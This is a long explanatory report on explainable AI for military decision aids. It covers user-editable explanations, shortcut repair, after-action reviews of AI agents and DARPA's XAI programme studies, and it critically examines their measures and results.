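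The average change in F1 was 0.006. A simple formula shows why better-than-chance edits can achieve so little. If users are right with probability *p*, then

average change = *p* × (gain from a right edit) − (1 − *p*) × (damage from a wrong one)

With *p* at 0.38, a right edit has to gain about 1.6 times as much as a wrong edit loses to break even. An interface can improve the result by helping users choose better edits, or by testing each edit and discarding the harmful ones. For a new aircraft type, though, there may be no other pictures to test the edits on.

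In a second version, users painted distinguishing parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip, on the picture. The system then listed other images that seemed to contain the same part, and users marked which matches were right or wrong. This gave them far more freedom. People familiar with the system seemed to do better than newcomers. The paper appeared before the work was finished and gives no accuracy figures for this version.

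The team got a clearer benefit when people chose between alternatives. A navigation program proposed five routes for following a spoken-style instruction through a building, and people picked the one that fitted best. On a score for how closely the route followed the instruction, the program alone got 60.2% and the program with a person got 69.0%. Always picking the best of the five would have scored 84.6%. (The paper describes the improvement as 9.2% in one place and 13% in another, and neither matches those scores.)

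Ferguson and colleagues write that explanations become considerably more useful when people can edit or explore them. Their evidence supports this for exploring and choosing, but the one measured result for editing was close to zero. Another DARPA team, at Berkeley, built a self-driving system that accepted written advice, and Turek reports that advice increased users' trust well beyond explanations alone. But people may trust a system more because it followed their advice, whether or not the advice was good.

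### Explanatory debugging

Editing gave better results in an older experiment. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, which looked like an email program and sorted messages into hockey and baseball. For each message, it showed the words behind the prediction and the classifier's confidence. A bar chart listed every word the classifier used, and the user could add or remove words or drag a bar to make a word count for more.

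In this approach, called explanatory debugging, the system explains its reasons accurately and completely without overwhelming the user, who then corrects the system by changing that same explanation. Users should be able to undo any change, because their feedback can make the predictions worse. They should also be able to see what each change did. EluciDebug marked rising and falling confidence with arrows and highlighted messages whose predicted topic had just changed.

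EluciDebug used a simple statistical classifier, so the edits could act directly on its arithmetic. The classifier estimated how likely a word was in each topic as

(added count + times the word appears in the topic) / (all added counts + all words in the topic)

The added count is normally 1 for every word, and dragging a bar changes it. Suppose hockey messages contain 200 words in all, "goalie" is 4 of them, and the classifier knows 100 different words. The estimate for "goalie" is (1 + 4) / (100 + 200), or 1.7%. If the user raises its added count to 16, the estimate becomes 20/315, or 6.3%. With ten times as much data, or 40 uses of "goalie" in 2,000 words, the same edit raises the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.6%. A correction can therefore weaken as data comes in, without anyone deciding to withdraw it. EluciDebug prevented this by increasing the user's count as the amount of data grew.

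The researchers gave 77 people half an hour to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty used the full system, which let them edit explanations, and 37 could only label messages. The first group's classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for the second group's, and improved about twice as much with each action. The first group also scored 52% higher on a test about how the classifier worked.

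When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list, the result reversed. People who could only label messages scored 0.94, against 0.87 for those who had the explanations. The first group had labelled an average of 182 messages each, and the second group 47. Correcting outputs in bulk can therefore work better than correcting reasons when examples are plentiful and quick to label. Examples of hostile aircraft and unsafe landing zones are scarce and slow to label, so the first result is more relevant to most military uses.

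The classifier also took into account how many messages were in each folder, much as the meaning of a Patriot alarm depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying. Even people with the full system scored 1.8 out of 8 on questions about this. They had learned which words mattered but not how the proportion of messages in each folder affected the answer.

EluciDebug probably did better than EQUAS because its explanation described the classifier exactly, its users knew the subject, and they could see at once when an edit had done harm. But its principle of always honouring the user's feedback looks risky in a military system, where a tired planner may enter a wrong correction. *Talking Back* (2025) describes an alternative called sceptical learning. When a user's new example seems to contradict an earlier one, the system points out the conflict, and the user can withdraw the new label or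 revise the old one. For landing zones, it might point out that the planner has just rejected a slope that the unit accepted last week.

### Whose rules are right

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extended editing to neural networks with a system called CoExplain, which summarises the network as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules. The user can rewrite the rules, and the system converts them back into a network. On request, it suggests better thresholds or a different order of rules. In the study, 43 people predicted incomes, house prices or heart disease. Some could only read the rules, some edited them by hand, and some edited them with the AI's help.

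| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data that followed the study's guideline rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on the original data and raised it by 22 on data that followed the guideline, a set of rules participants had received as background knowledge. Whether the edits improved the system depends on which data is closer to reality. A planner's rules may well be better than the old data if the unit's doctrine has changed since the system was trained. But if the planner is mistaken, the system will now repeat the mistake in every plan. Finding out which has happened requires cases that come from neither the planner nor the original training data.

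People in both editing groups were also much better at predicting what the system would do, which helps in deciding when to rely on it. This was to be expected, since they had written some of the rules themselves. In an earlier round with 14 people, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over more accurate ones. One participant said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. A confident expert may likewise prefer a landing-zone tool that follows their own reasoning over a more accurate one.

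### Learning from corrected explanations

Most people cannot rewrite the rules of an image classifier, but they can point to the part of a picture that it should have used. Explanatory interactive learning relies on this ability. The system shows a picture, its label and the region that drove the label. The user marks what is wrong with the region, and the developers use many such corrections to update the model. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical classifier that relies on background cues in an X-ray. Its accuracy can look excellent on the original data, so people notice the fault only when they see the region it used.

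The method depends on people giving good corrections over long sessions. In two experiments, 713 people saw blurred pictures with a box that supposedly marked a face found by a classifier, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. Their feedback was generally good, and it made little difference whether the classifier's errors came early or late. But the classifier was fictitious, so the study measured the quality of the corrections and not whether they would have improved a real one. Marking a face is also easier than marking which part of a radar image shows that a vehicle is a decoy.

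The paper describes a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, which found that correcting a model lowered people's trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy. Lower trust could be appropriate if the model was bad, but it could also lead a planner who has spent an afternoon fixing errors to reject good recommendations the next day.

Even when corrections reach a real system, users may overestimate their effect. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system joint physical activities by demonstrating and describing them. Eighteen found it easy to correct what the system had learned. After feedback, usually a single round, the system's programs were 16.7% more complete on average, but the 6.9% gain in correctness was not statistically significant.

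Researchers also have to show that the content of the corrections made the difference, since retraining on extra pictures can improve a model by itself. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person compared original pictures with altered versions and decided which altered ones to add to the training data. As a control, a program accepted or discarded pictures at random. If the random choices had worked as well, the person's judgement would have contributed nothing.

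### New errors from a fix

People should check that a model has the suspected fault before they repair it. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) notes that many popular explanation methods do not reliably show what a model does, so a user may correct a reason that the model never used. *UNMASK* (2026) offers a simple check for text classifiers. It finds training examples that contain the suspected cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with that cue, and measures how often the model gives the associated label anyway. Suppose an analyst suspects that a classifier relies on the word "urgent" to flag intelligence reports as threats. If it flags 30% of harmless reports containing the word and 5% of those without it, the analyst is probably right.

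The same check is useful after the repair, because the model may still rely on a version of the shortcut. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) successfully trained a bird classifier to stop relying on the background of each photograph, even though the background perfectly predicted the label in the training data. A similar method corrected shortcuts in chest X-ray classification. But the penalty used in training sometimes missed the concept it targeted, for example because the concept moved to a different part of the model's internal representation or took a form that the penalty didn't measure. A test that checked only the concept's original location would then wrongly indicate that the repair had worked.

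Reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut may also increase its dependence on others, as happened in research cited by the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024). *SWEET* (2026) edits the internal weights of language models to stop irrelevant details from affecting their mathematical reasoning. Across five models and five benchmarks, average accuracy improved on both the original questions and questions with irrelevant details added, but it fell for some combinations of model and benchmark.

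An average can hide the same thing in a military system. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test tracks right, and 920 after a repair. The repair may have fixed 20 errors and caused none, or fixed 70 and caused 50. In the second case, operators who had learned where the old version failed would face 50 new errors on tracks that the classifier used to get right. The testers know which tracks those are, and the operators need that list along with the update.

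## Questioning an AI after the mission: after-action review

People have to find out what a model gets wrong before they can repair it, and they rarely have time for that during a mission. Armies already look for faults afterwards through after-action reviews, in which a unit meets after an exercise to work out what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to change. The US Army devised the method in the 1970s. It depends on questioning the people who took part, so if software controlled some of the soldiers, the unit has nobody to question about what those soldiers did.

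### Asking a simulated soldier

The Army ran into this problem with Full Spectrum Command, a training game that the University of Southern California and a commercial studio, Quicksilver Software, built for it. The player is a captain commanding about 120 simulated infantrymen in a town. The captain gives each platoon a task for each phase of the mission, revises the orders as the situation changes, and then reviews the result with an instructor.

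*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) says that players of games with AI-controlled soldiers may feel that their orders have no effect, or blame the AI for their own failures. For example, when a player orders a platoon to clear a building, the software sends one squad to secure the perimeter and the rest to assault the building, then divides the assault into floors and the floors into rooms. A separate, faster part of the program makes soldiers take cover or return fire. It is therefore hard to see how one soldier crouching in a doorway relates to the player's order.

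During the mission, the game's software keeps an event log, adding a timed record whenever a soldier fires, a unit forms or changes, or a task starts or changes. A mission of 30 minutes to two hours produces thousands or tens of thousands of records. When the review starts, the software uses a set of rules to pick out nine kinds of event, such as a death, a unit's first contact with the enemy or the end of a platoon's task, and marks each event in colour on a timeline. A cluster of marks suggests a moment worth looking at.

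The captain then moves the replay to that moment, and the software uses the log to reconstruct the state of every unit at the time. Clicking on a friendly soldier opens a menu of five questions about his platoon's mission, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The software answers in English by filling in a sentence template with the details. The templates keep answers short, which sometimes makes them misleading. For example, the ammunition answer stays "green" until a platoon has used 75% of its supply, so a platoon with barely a quarter left can still look well stocked.

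A fixed menu guarantees that the system can answer every question it offers, but none of the five is a why question. Van Lent and colleagues describe a captain who wants to know why the platoon must secure the perimeter before the assault. The software contained the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Writing a reason into every task would be laborious, so they preferred a planner that would work out the behaviour from basic principles. The same process would then produce both the behaviour and the explanation, so the two would have to match.

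Early versions of the game also explained what squads and four-man fire teams were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep the captain's attention on the platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. That may be reasonable in a game that teaches doctrine, but a system that somebody has to evaluate should keep such explanations.

In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60% of soldiers thought the game had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The results did not mention the explanation feature, so they don't show whether it helped anyone learn.

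### What the log left out

Debrief, an older system from 1994, could go further. It stored a simulated pilot's state throughout a mission, then changed parts of that state during the review to find out which parts had affected the pilot's next decision. For example, if the pilot would have turned away even with the enemy twice as far off, the distance was not the reason. But Debrief relied on features of one particular AI architecture, and Full Spectrum Command did not attempt such experiments.

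In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* (2005), Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues described a successor that worked with both Full Spectrum Command and a second Army simulator, OneSAF. They found that a good log is enough to answer who, what, where and when, but that answering how and why also requires access to the behaviour model, the part of the software that determines how units carry out tasks. In OneSAF, a fire team throws a grenade into a room before entering, to suppress enemy fire. The explanation system could not explain why the team threw the grenade, because nothing in the software linked the throw to that purpose. It also could not explain why the team had not done something else, because the software did not state the conditions for each action in a form the explanation system could read.

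"When" in this research means the time of an event. The log of one mission can show that a soldier started a task at 2:32, but finding the conditions in which the software handles that task badly requires the logs of many missions and a judgement about each.

A sample dialogue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, shows how much the user still has to work out, even when asking the simpler questions. A student asks an enemy soldier, Gligoric, about his health at 2:26, and he is unhurt. At 4:16 the system first reports that he is withdrawing and then, when the student asks about his health again, that he has been killed. The student goes back to 2:32 and asks a Private Evans what he is shooting at. Evans answers that it is "an entity" 125 metres from a doorway, and the student has to work out whether this was Gligoric. Lane and colleagues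 acknowledge that the student is responsible for asking the right soldiers the right questions.

Many of the gaps arose because developers made decisions about logging before anyone thought about explanation. The table lists the records needed to answer each question.

| What a reviewer may ask | What the system must record | What happened in the two simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Where was this soldier at 2:32? | Positions at regular intervals | Full Spectrum Command logged events only, so a soldier's position was usually unknown between them |
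| What was the unit doing, and who had which role? | The task under way and each soldier's part in it | OneSAF logged neither, and the researchers added them by hand |
| Was this an order or a reaction? | The source of each action, and what triggered it | OneSAF's weapon-firing routine left no trace of its reasons |
| Why did it do that? | The goal of each action and the conditions that allowed it | Neither simulator supplied this |
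| Did it change its mind? | Markers that group small changes into one decision | Full Spectrum Command updated a new task several times in 0.002 seconds, which looked like indecision |

The researchers had used the original plan to identify each unit's current task, so the answer was wrong whenever a unit had to abandon the plan and withdraw.

Gomboc and colleagues also recommend logging what the user did, including menu choices and their timing. For a decision aid in a real command post, the log should include the software version, the input data as it arrived and the contents of the screen. A neural network has no written goals to log, but testers who have the exact model and inputs can rerun a decision and change one fact at a time, as Debrief did. Developers have to plan for all this early, because Gomboc and colleagues found that adding it to a finished simulator is not feasible without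 extensive revision. Full Spectrum Command already had debugging code that could have recorded much of the missing information, but almost all of it was switched off.

### Seven steps for judging a learning agent

Researchers at Oregon State University started instead with the reviewer's procedure. In an earlier experiment, they had given 124 people different explanations of a game-playing agent. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, report that no explanation was best throughout, and that participants got no better at predicting the agent's moves over 14 decisions. The researchers came to think that participants were spending much of their effort working out how to assess an agent at all.

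So they adapted the Army's review. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, introduced the result as After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. The Army's version is a group discussion, while this one guides a single assessor through seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the situation and the rules of the assessment.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
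3. The assessor writes down what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches, then describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and then sees the agent's own explanation.
6. The assessor decides what to change, and whether to let the agent make such decisions on their behalf.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review, the assessor draws overall conclusions.

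In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried after-action review on a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players buy troops in each round and send them down two lanes to destroy the other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent predicts the results of its best options two rounds ahead, and the explanation shows part of that calculation as a branching diagram.

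In the first study, 11 students reviewed every third decision of a game, one student at a time. Only one said the procedure didn't help. Some found the questions repetitive, while others said the procedure kept their thinking organised. But several became certain of the agent's long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead and the diagram showed no such plan. Montese notes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that it is hard to understand why an agent acts from its behaviour alone, but these students also had an explanation, and several still read too much into it.

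The second study compared two explanations. Eleven people saw a score for each action the agent had considered, and another 11 could also see what it expected to follow. Everybody reviewed the same seven decisions by the same agent. The people with the fuller explanation made 48 statements that drew on it, against 20 in the other group, and ten of the 11 made at least one, against five. (The 68 statements came from 50 written answers, so some answers evidently counted more than once.)

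The difference in content matters more. People who saw only scores reported four faults, all disagreements with the agent's strategy. People who saw the predictions could check them against what happened next. One noticed that the agent had prepared for an attack in the bottom lane, but the attack came in the top lane. The groups were too small for useful statistics. Everyone used the procedure, so neither study could show that it was better than an unguided review.

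### Searching for known faults

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, made that comparison with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken an AI class. A coin toss assigned 33 to the review procedure and 32 to look for faults however they liked. Everyone saw the same explanation of two decisions. The explanation contained ten faults, which had occurred naturally, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. In one, the agent expected two new units from a building that could produce only one.

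| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults (precision) | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues write that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of faults they found was about three times as high, which is still a large improvement.

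The cause is less clear. The people with the procedure answered more questions, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one branch of the diagram before starting another. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions. Both groups predicted the agent's move beforehand, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether that step helps.

Even with the procedure, the average reviewer missed more than three quarters of the faults. That is a reason to go back to the Army's habit of reviewing in groups. If each reviewer had a 23% chance of finding a fault, and their chances were independent, five reviewers would find it with probability

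1 − (1 − 0.23)⁵ ≈ 73%

The real figure would probably be lower, because faults that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for the others too. The false reports would also add up. These reviewers made about 11 each, roughly twice as many as the people without the procedure.

### From one error to a pattern

A live display can explain the decision in front of the user, but in a review, users can compare the explanations for hundreds of decisions to find out when the system fails. For example, the crew of the hypothetical warship with the faulty receiver could go through three months of non-hostile tracks.

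| Ship's receiver | Non-hostile tracks | Wrongly labelled hostile | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 260 | 3 | about 1% |
| Dropping replies | 40 | 9 | about 23% |

The officer on watch could have noticed that one label rested on a missing reply. The table shows that the classifier is unreliable whenever the receiver is, and the crew can act on that before the next alarm. Making the table requires a log of the receiver's condition and a review of the correct labels as well as the wrong ones. If the receiver had been failing three quarters of the time, finding it at fault during nine of 12 errors would not link the errors to the receiver. Full Spectrum Command's timeline would be a poor guide for this review because it mostly marks deaths and wounds, so a reviewer who follows the marks will skip the uneventful decisions.

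Reviewers also need a way to search. Some people in the second Oregon State study wanted to know why the agent had left money unspent, and Dodge and colleagues suggest a tool that would collect every decision of a chosen type. ASQ-IT, a tool of roughly this kind, lets users query an agent's behaviour. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a test in which 13 people with some AI training looked for faults in a simulated driver. The researchers had made the driver by combining two agents, one of which sometimes tried to hit other cars. A later account, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), explains that the researchers chose this task because they expected repeated searching to help people find faults.

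An after-action review cannot change the decision it examines, and a hasty review can make the next decision worse. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders introduced a standby precaution that contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. It can lead them to judge whether a decision was reasonable or reckless by how it turned out. Khanna and colleagues told all participants at the start that the agent would lose, which may have made innocent decisions look suspicious and added to the false reports. Both groups were told this, so the comparison between them still holds.

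The replay in Full Spectrum Command could encourage the same bias. During the mission, the captain sees the town from one position on the ground, but the review shows everything from above, including enemies the captain could not have seen. A fairer replay would start with the captain's view and reveal the rest only after the reviewers had judged the decision. The third step of AAR/AI partly guards against this bias, because a written prediction is hard to misremember. One student in the first study doubted the need for written notes because the student was "fairly confident" of remembering what had occurred.

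Reviewers should also judge a decision separately from its result. Khanna and colleagues count a bad decision as a failure even if the agent later recovers from it. By that standard, a crew that fired on a real missile because of a faulty check would still have a failure to report.

### Getting the finding to the developers

In an Army review, the soldiers who made the mistakes are present and can do better next time, but reviewing an AI system does not change it unless someone takes the findings to the people who maintain it. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the assessors' cards could help, because the cards allow comparisons between assessors and could accompany a system as a record of how people evaluated it.

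Developers would still have to sort through the reports, and with fewer than one in five describing a real fault, they might soon stop reading. A report is easier to check if it includes the system's saved state, the result the reviewer expected and a count of similar cases. The reviewers' own labels could help with the count. In the fault-finding experiment, people who labelled problems with terms from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher, perhaps because the labels helped them recognise the same fault elsewhere. Khanna and colleagues caution that locating a fault may not be enough to fix it. Someone still has to choose the right kind of correction and tell the unit what to do in the meantime.

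### Replaying the decision

The review procedure has also spread beyond games. *How Far Are We?* (2023) adapted its steps so that people learning software engineering could assess a generative AI tool's faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) sets a stricter test for a reviewer's conclusions, judging explanations of learning agents by whether they lead to repairs.

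*ReplayRCA* (2026) applies a similar standard to software agents that carry out tasks by calling tools. The reviewer gets a transcript of a failed run, without being told exactly what was wrong with the result, and must name one step and a different action to take there. The testers restore the environment to its state before that step, carry out the new action and let the agent continue without further help. They repeat this several times and score the reviewer by the share of replays in which the agent completes the task.

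A plausible explanation of the failure scores nothing on this test unless it leads to an action that works. But a high score doesn't prove that the reviewer found the original mistake, because an action at step 12 may make up for an error at step 5. Some runs might also succeed on a second attempt without any change, so testers need to compare the score with the success rate of unchanged reruns. The method works only where testers can restore the exact situation, which for most military systems means using a simulator. A review of the warship's false alarm would find the faulty receiver only if the simulator could reproduce the fault.

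## Testing whether explanations help: DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Replaying a failed run can show whether an explanation leads to a repair, but most users of a military AI system will never repair it. An explanation helps them if they make better decisions with it than without it. DARPA's Explainable AI programme started from the six user questions and ran from 2017 to 2021. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies.

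### How DARPA organised the research

DARPA wanted models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and a psychological account of what makes an explanation work. It had 11 teams each develop both models and an interface, so that every interface had a model to explain. In his slides, Gunning had expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year and to include specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction. A twelfth team, led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, worked on the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

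Every team worked on data analysis, autonomous systems or both. The data analysis problems were versions of the intelligence analyst's job of deciding which flagged items to pursue. EQUAS, with its editable explanations, was one of these projects. In the autonomy problems, a learned program controls a simulated drone or game character, for example. The user reviews the program's behaviour after a mission and decides which future missions to give it.

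Several bidders asked who the intended user of the explanations was. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the user was an expert in the subject matter but not in AI, and explanations did not have to be tailored to a user's level of expertise. DARPA planned to recruit people with average expertise for the later evaluations.

This made the research simpler, because when participants know about the same amount, a difference between two results is more likely to come from the explanations. But it left open whether an explanation that works for an average analyst also works for a new analyst or a commander. DARPA also told bidders that it would not count processing time in the evaluation, so a system could do well with explanations that would arrive too late for a Patriot crew.

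### What counted as a good explanation

DARPA's evaluation framework had four main measures. The last column of the table adds, for each measure, a problem that a high score could hide.

| Measure | What testers would look at | What a high score could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is | The explanation is convincing but wrong |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system's decisions, strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do | Users don't apply this knowledge when they decide |
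| Task performance | Whether users decide better with the explanation | Users simply agree more often with advice that is usually right |
| Trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to | A questionnaire has recorded confidence, whether or not the system deserved it |

In 2019, correcting errors still counted only as extra credit, and Gunning and Aha left it out of their list of what the evaluations would measure. The closest item on the list was whether users could predict how to intervene, which was part of the mental model measure.

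The evaluation plan compared three versions of the same system: one that explained every output, one that gave only some of the explanations, and one that gave none. The partial version could show which explanations helped, whereas in the Navy's evaluation nobody could tell which module had helped. Teams would also test a conventional system that could not produce explanations, to find out whether making a model explainable had reduced its accuracy.

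DARPA had meant all the teams to work on common problems in the second phase. Looking back as the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that it had soon become clear that trying many approaches on different problems would be more valuable. The evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its user study, including the task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This score indicates whether a study could give a reliable answer, but because the studies used different tasks, their results don't support a single conclusion about explanations.

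### Higher trust without better predictions

Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, ran several studies that illustrate why the choice of measure matters. Its method, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), changes features of a situation, records how the AI's output changes, and turns the results into short written explanations.

The first study, *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019), used software that detects pedestrians. It reports that the explanations increased trust and acceptance among 22 participants but did not make them better at predicting what the system would do.

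The second used Amidar, an old video game in which the player collects points by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent played well only on boards almost identical to those in its training. It did worse when they removed an enemy, even though this should have made the game easier.

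Their interface therefore concentrated on when to trust the agent. One panel listed small changes to the board, with a green border if the agent would still earn at least about 75% of its usual score and a red one if it would not. A graph plotted how far the current position was from anything in the training data against how badly the agent was misjudging its prospects:

value estimate error = sum, over the rest of the game, of |reward the agent expected − reward it actually went on to get|

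If the agent predicts 50, 40 and 30 points at three successive moments and the true figures are 45, 20 and 30, the error is 5 + 20 + 0 = 25. This is a good measure of how accurately the agent assesses its position, but the researchers had to run each game to the end to calculate it. An operator in the middle of a mission would need a substitute, such as the error so far.

Eighteen people watched three agents play, some with this interface and some with a plain one. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. This increase was statistically significant according to the abstract, but not according to the results section (p = .058). That p-value fits only a one-sided test, which checks for an increase but not a decrease. A two-sided test would give about .12. Acceptance rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02. Participants also used 36 still frames to predict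 how the agents would perform, and those with explanations did only slightly better.

The questionnaires are a bigger problem than the small sample. One item on the trust scale was "I am confident in the Automated Game Player", and another was about whether users could judge when to trust it. Suppose a user learns from the red borders that the agent can't cope with unfamiliar boards. Her rating on the second item might rise from 2 to 5 while her confidence falls from 4 to 1. The average would stay at 3, although she now knows what DARPA wanted users to know. The four acceptance items were about the interface, such as whether it would be a useful aid to understanding the agent. People found the fuller interface more useful than the plain one, but that doesn't show they were willing to accept the agent.

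### An agent without reasons

A later paper, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), explains what had gone wrong with the Amidar agent. The researchers had wanted to tell users, for instance, that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have carried on. But when they removed the enemy, the agent did not respond consistently. They spent a lot of time debugging the explanation software before they suspected the agent.

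The agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule behind them. The researchers compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what he would have done in a different scene. Any sensible-sounding answer to "Why did you do that?" would have been false. The failed attempt was still informative because it showed that the agent had no consistent reasons, and users should not rely on such an agent in a new situation. A developer who had asked a language model to write a plausible reason for each move would have missed this.

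Even when an agent behaves consistently, many different changes could have altered its decision, and the interface has to select which ones to present as an explanation. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy, in which some flowers died but would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. People regard only the gardener's failure to do so as an explanation. How to automate that judgement was still an open research question.

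### The StarCraft II study

For its final study, the company built a small battle in StarCraft II. Two groups of five marines defend a base against three attackers at a time. The player can control both groups or hand one to an AI helper. Each surviving marine is worth 20 points, and the base's supply depot is worth up to 100.

The researchers had deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the waves. For example, it might stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd. So players had a good reason to learn when to use it, and they could also prevent this failure by drawing enemies away from that corner.

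After playing, participants went through a replay that explained each of the AI's actions. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, which describes the software, gives the example that the AI would have moved somewhere else if there had been more than two enemies in the top half of the screen. These explanations came from a separate model of the AI, trained on several hundred games. The model was over 99% accurate on games it had not seen, but it might be less accurate in the altered situations that the explanations describe.

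This time the explanations did help. Participants had a better understanding of when the AI would do well or badly, and they scored higher with it. They used it more in the waves it could handle and less in the others. Practice may have contributed, since the explanations came after participants had played with the AI, but the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. The paper doesn't state how many people took part.

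The conditions were also favourable. The faults followed fixed rules, so an explanation could reveal them, and participants were not in combat while reading. An experimenter introduced each part of the interface, and participants read explanations aloud and interpreted them before exploring on their own. An earlier version of the study, with a more complicated battle and AI, had only limited success because an hour was not enough to explain that AI to someone without a background in the subject.

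Some participants still held on to wrong ideas about the AI. A few saw it fail and no longer wanted to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. One participant spoke of the AI as if it were a struggling comrade, saying "I would have to bail him out". Soldiers are likely to treat an AI like a person too, since they are used to predicting other soldiers.

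### What the managers concluded

The firmest conclusion in the retrospective by Gunning and colleagues is that user studies remain the best way to assess explanations, although they are hard to design and most need more than one kind of measure. The most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. About 85% of the participants worked through a study on their own, for instance on a crowdwork website. This approach makes large samples affordable but provides little evidence about trained officers.

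The managers also found evidence that training a model to produce explanations can improve the model, because it gives the model more to learn from. This was unexpected, since in 2016 DARPA had anticipated a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the managers did not think the benefit would appear in every case. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that predicts which explanations work. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead, so designers still have to test each new explanation on people.

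By 2021 the managers had also concluded that no single solution would work for everyone, because different users need different explanations. Their example is a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient and a review board. This conclusion differed from the advice given to bidders five years earlier, which said that explanations need not be tailored to expertise.

### What people in different jobs asked for

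Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), a group that included IHMC researchers, then asked people what they wanted explained. For *Explainable AI*, they interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel, for an average of 23 minutes each. They used the interviews to compile a "playbook" of what people in each role wanted to know and whom they needed to reach. The table gives the parts most relevant to armed forces.

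| Role | What they wanted explained | What they needed access to |
|---|---|---|
| User | How the system works overall and in particular cases, and what data it takes in | Developers, and a chance to try out different inputs |
| Trainer | Plenty of edge cases, and how to tell when the system is approaching one | – |
| Evaluator | How the system handles trade-offs in operational conditions | Its designers, and a network of experienced users |
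| Procurement officer | What data trained the model, and whether it fits the data in the field | Engineers, practitioners, and vendors who don't oversimplify |
| Lawyer | Biases, assumptions and limits, and the features the system relies on | The development team |

Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got. At least 11 of the 18 wanted to know about the data, and fewer wanted to understand the inner workings of the AI. Many preferred to "poke around" by changing an input to see what happened, and when that was not enough they looked for a developer to ask. One easy improvement to an explanation interface may therefore be a way to contact someone who knows the system.

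These answers fit poorly with the systems the programme's researchers were building, many of which kept a window of explanations permanently open and explained one output at a time. The interviewees more often asked how a system worked in general, and they wanted to see it handle difficult cases. An analyst who briefed commanders said he would not use a tool he did not understand. He had to explain its answers to somebody else, and a heatmap would not have helped him much with that.

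The study contains little from current operators. All the participants had postgraduate degrees and held mid-career or senior posts, and the four who described themselves as end-users had other main jobs by then. The study also measured what people said they wanted, which may not be what would help them decide.

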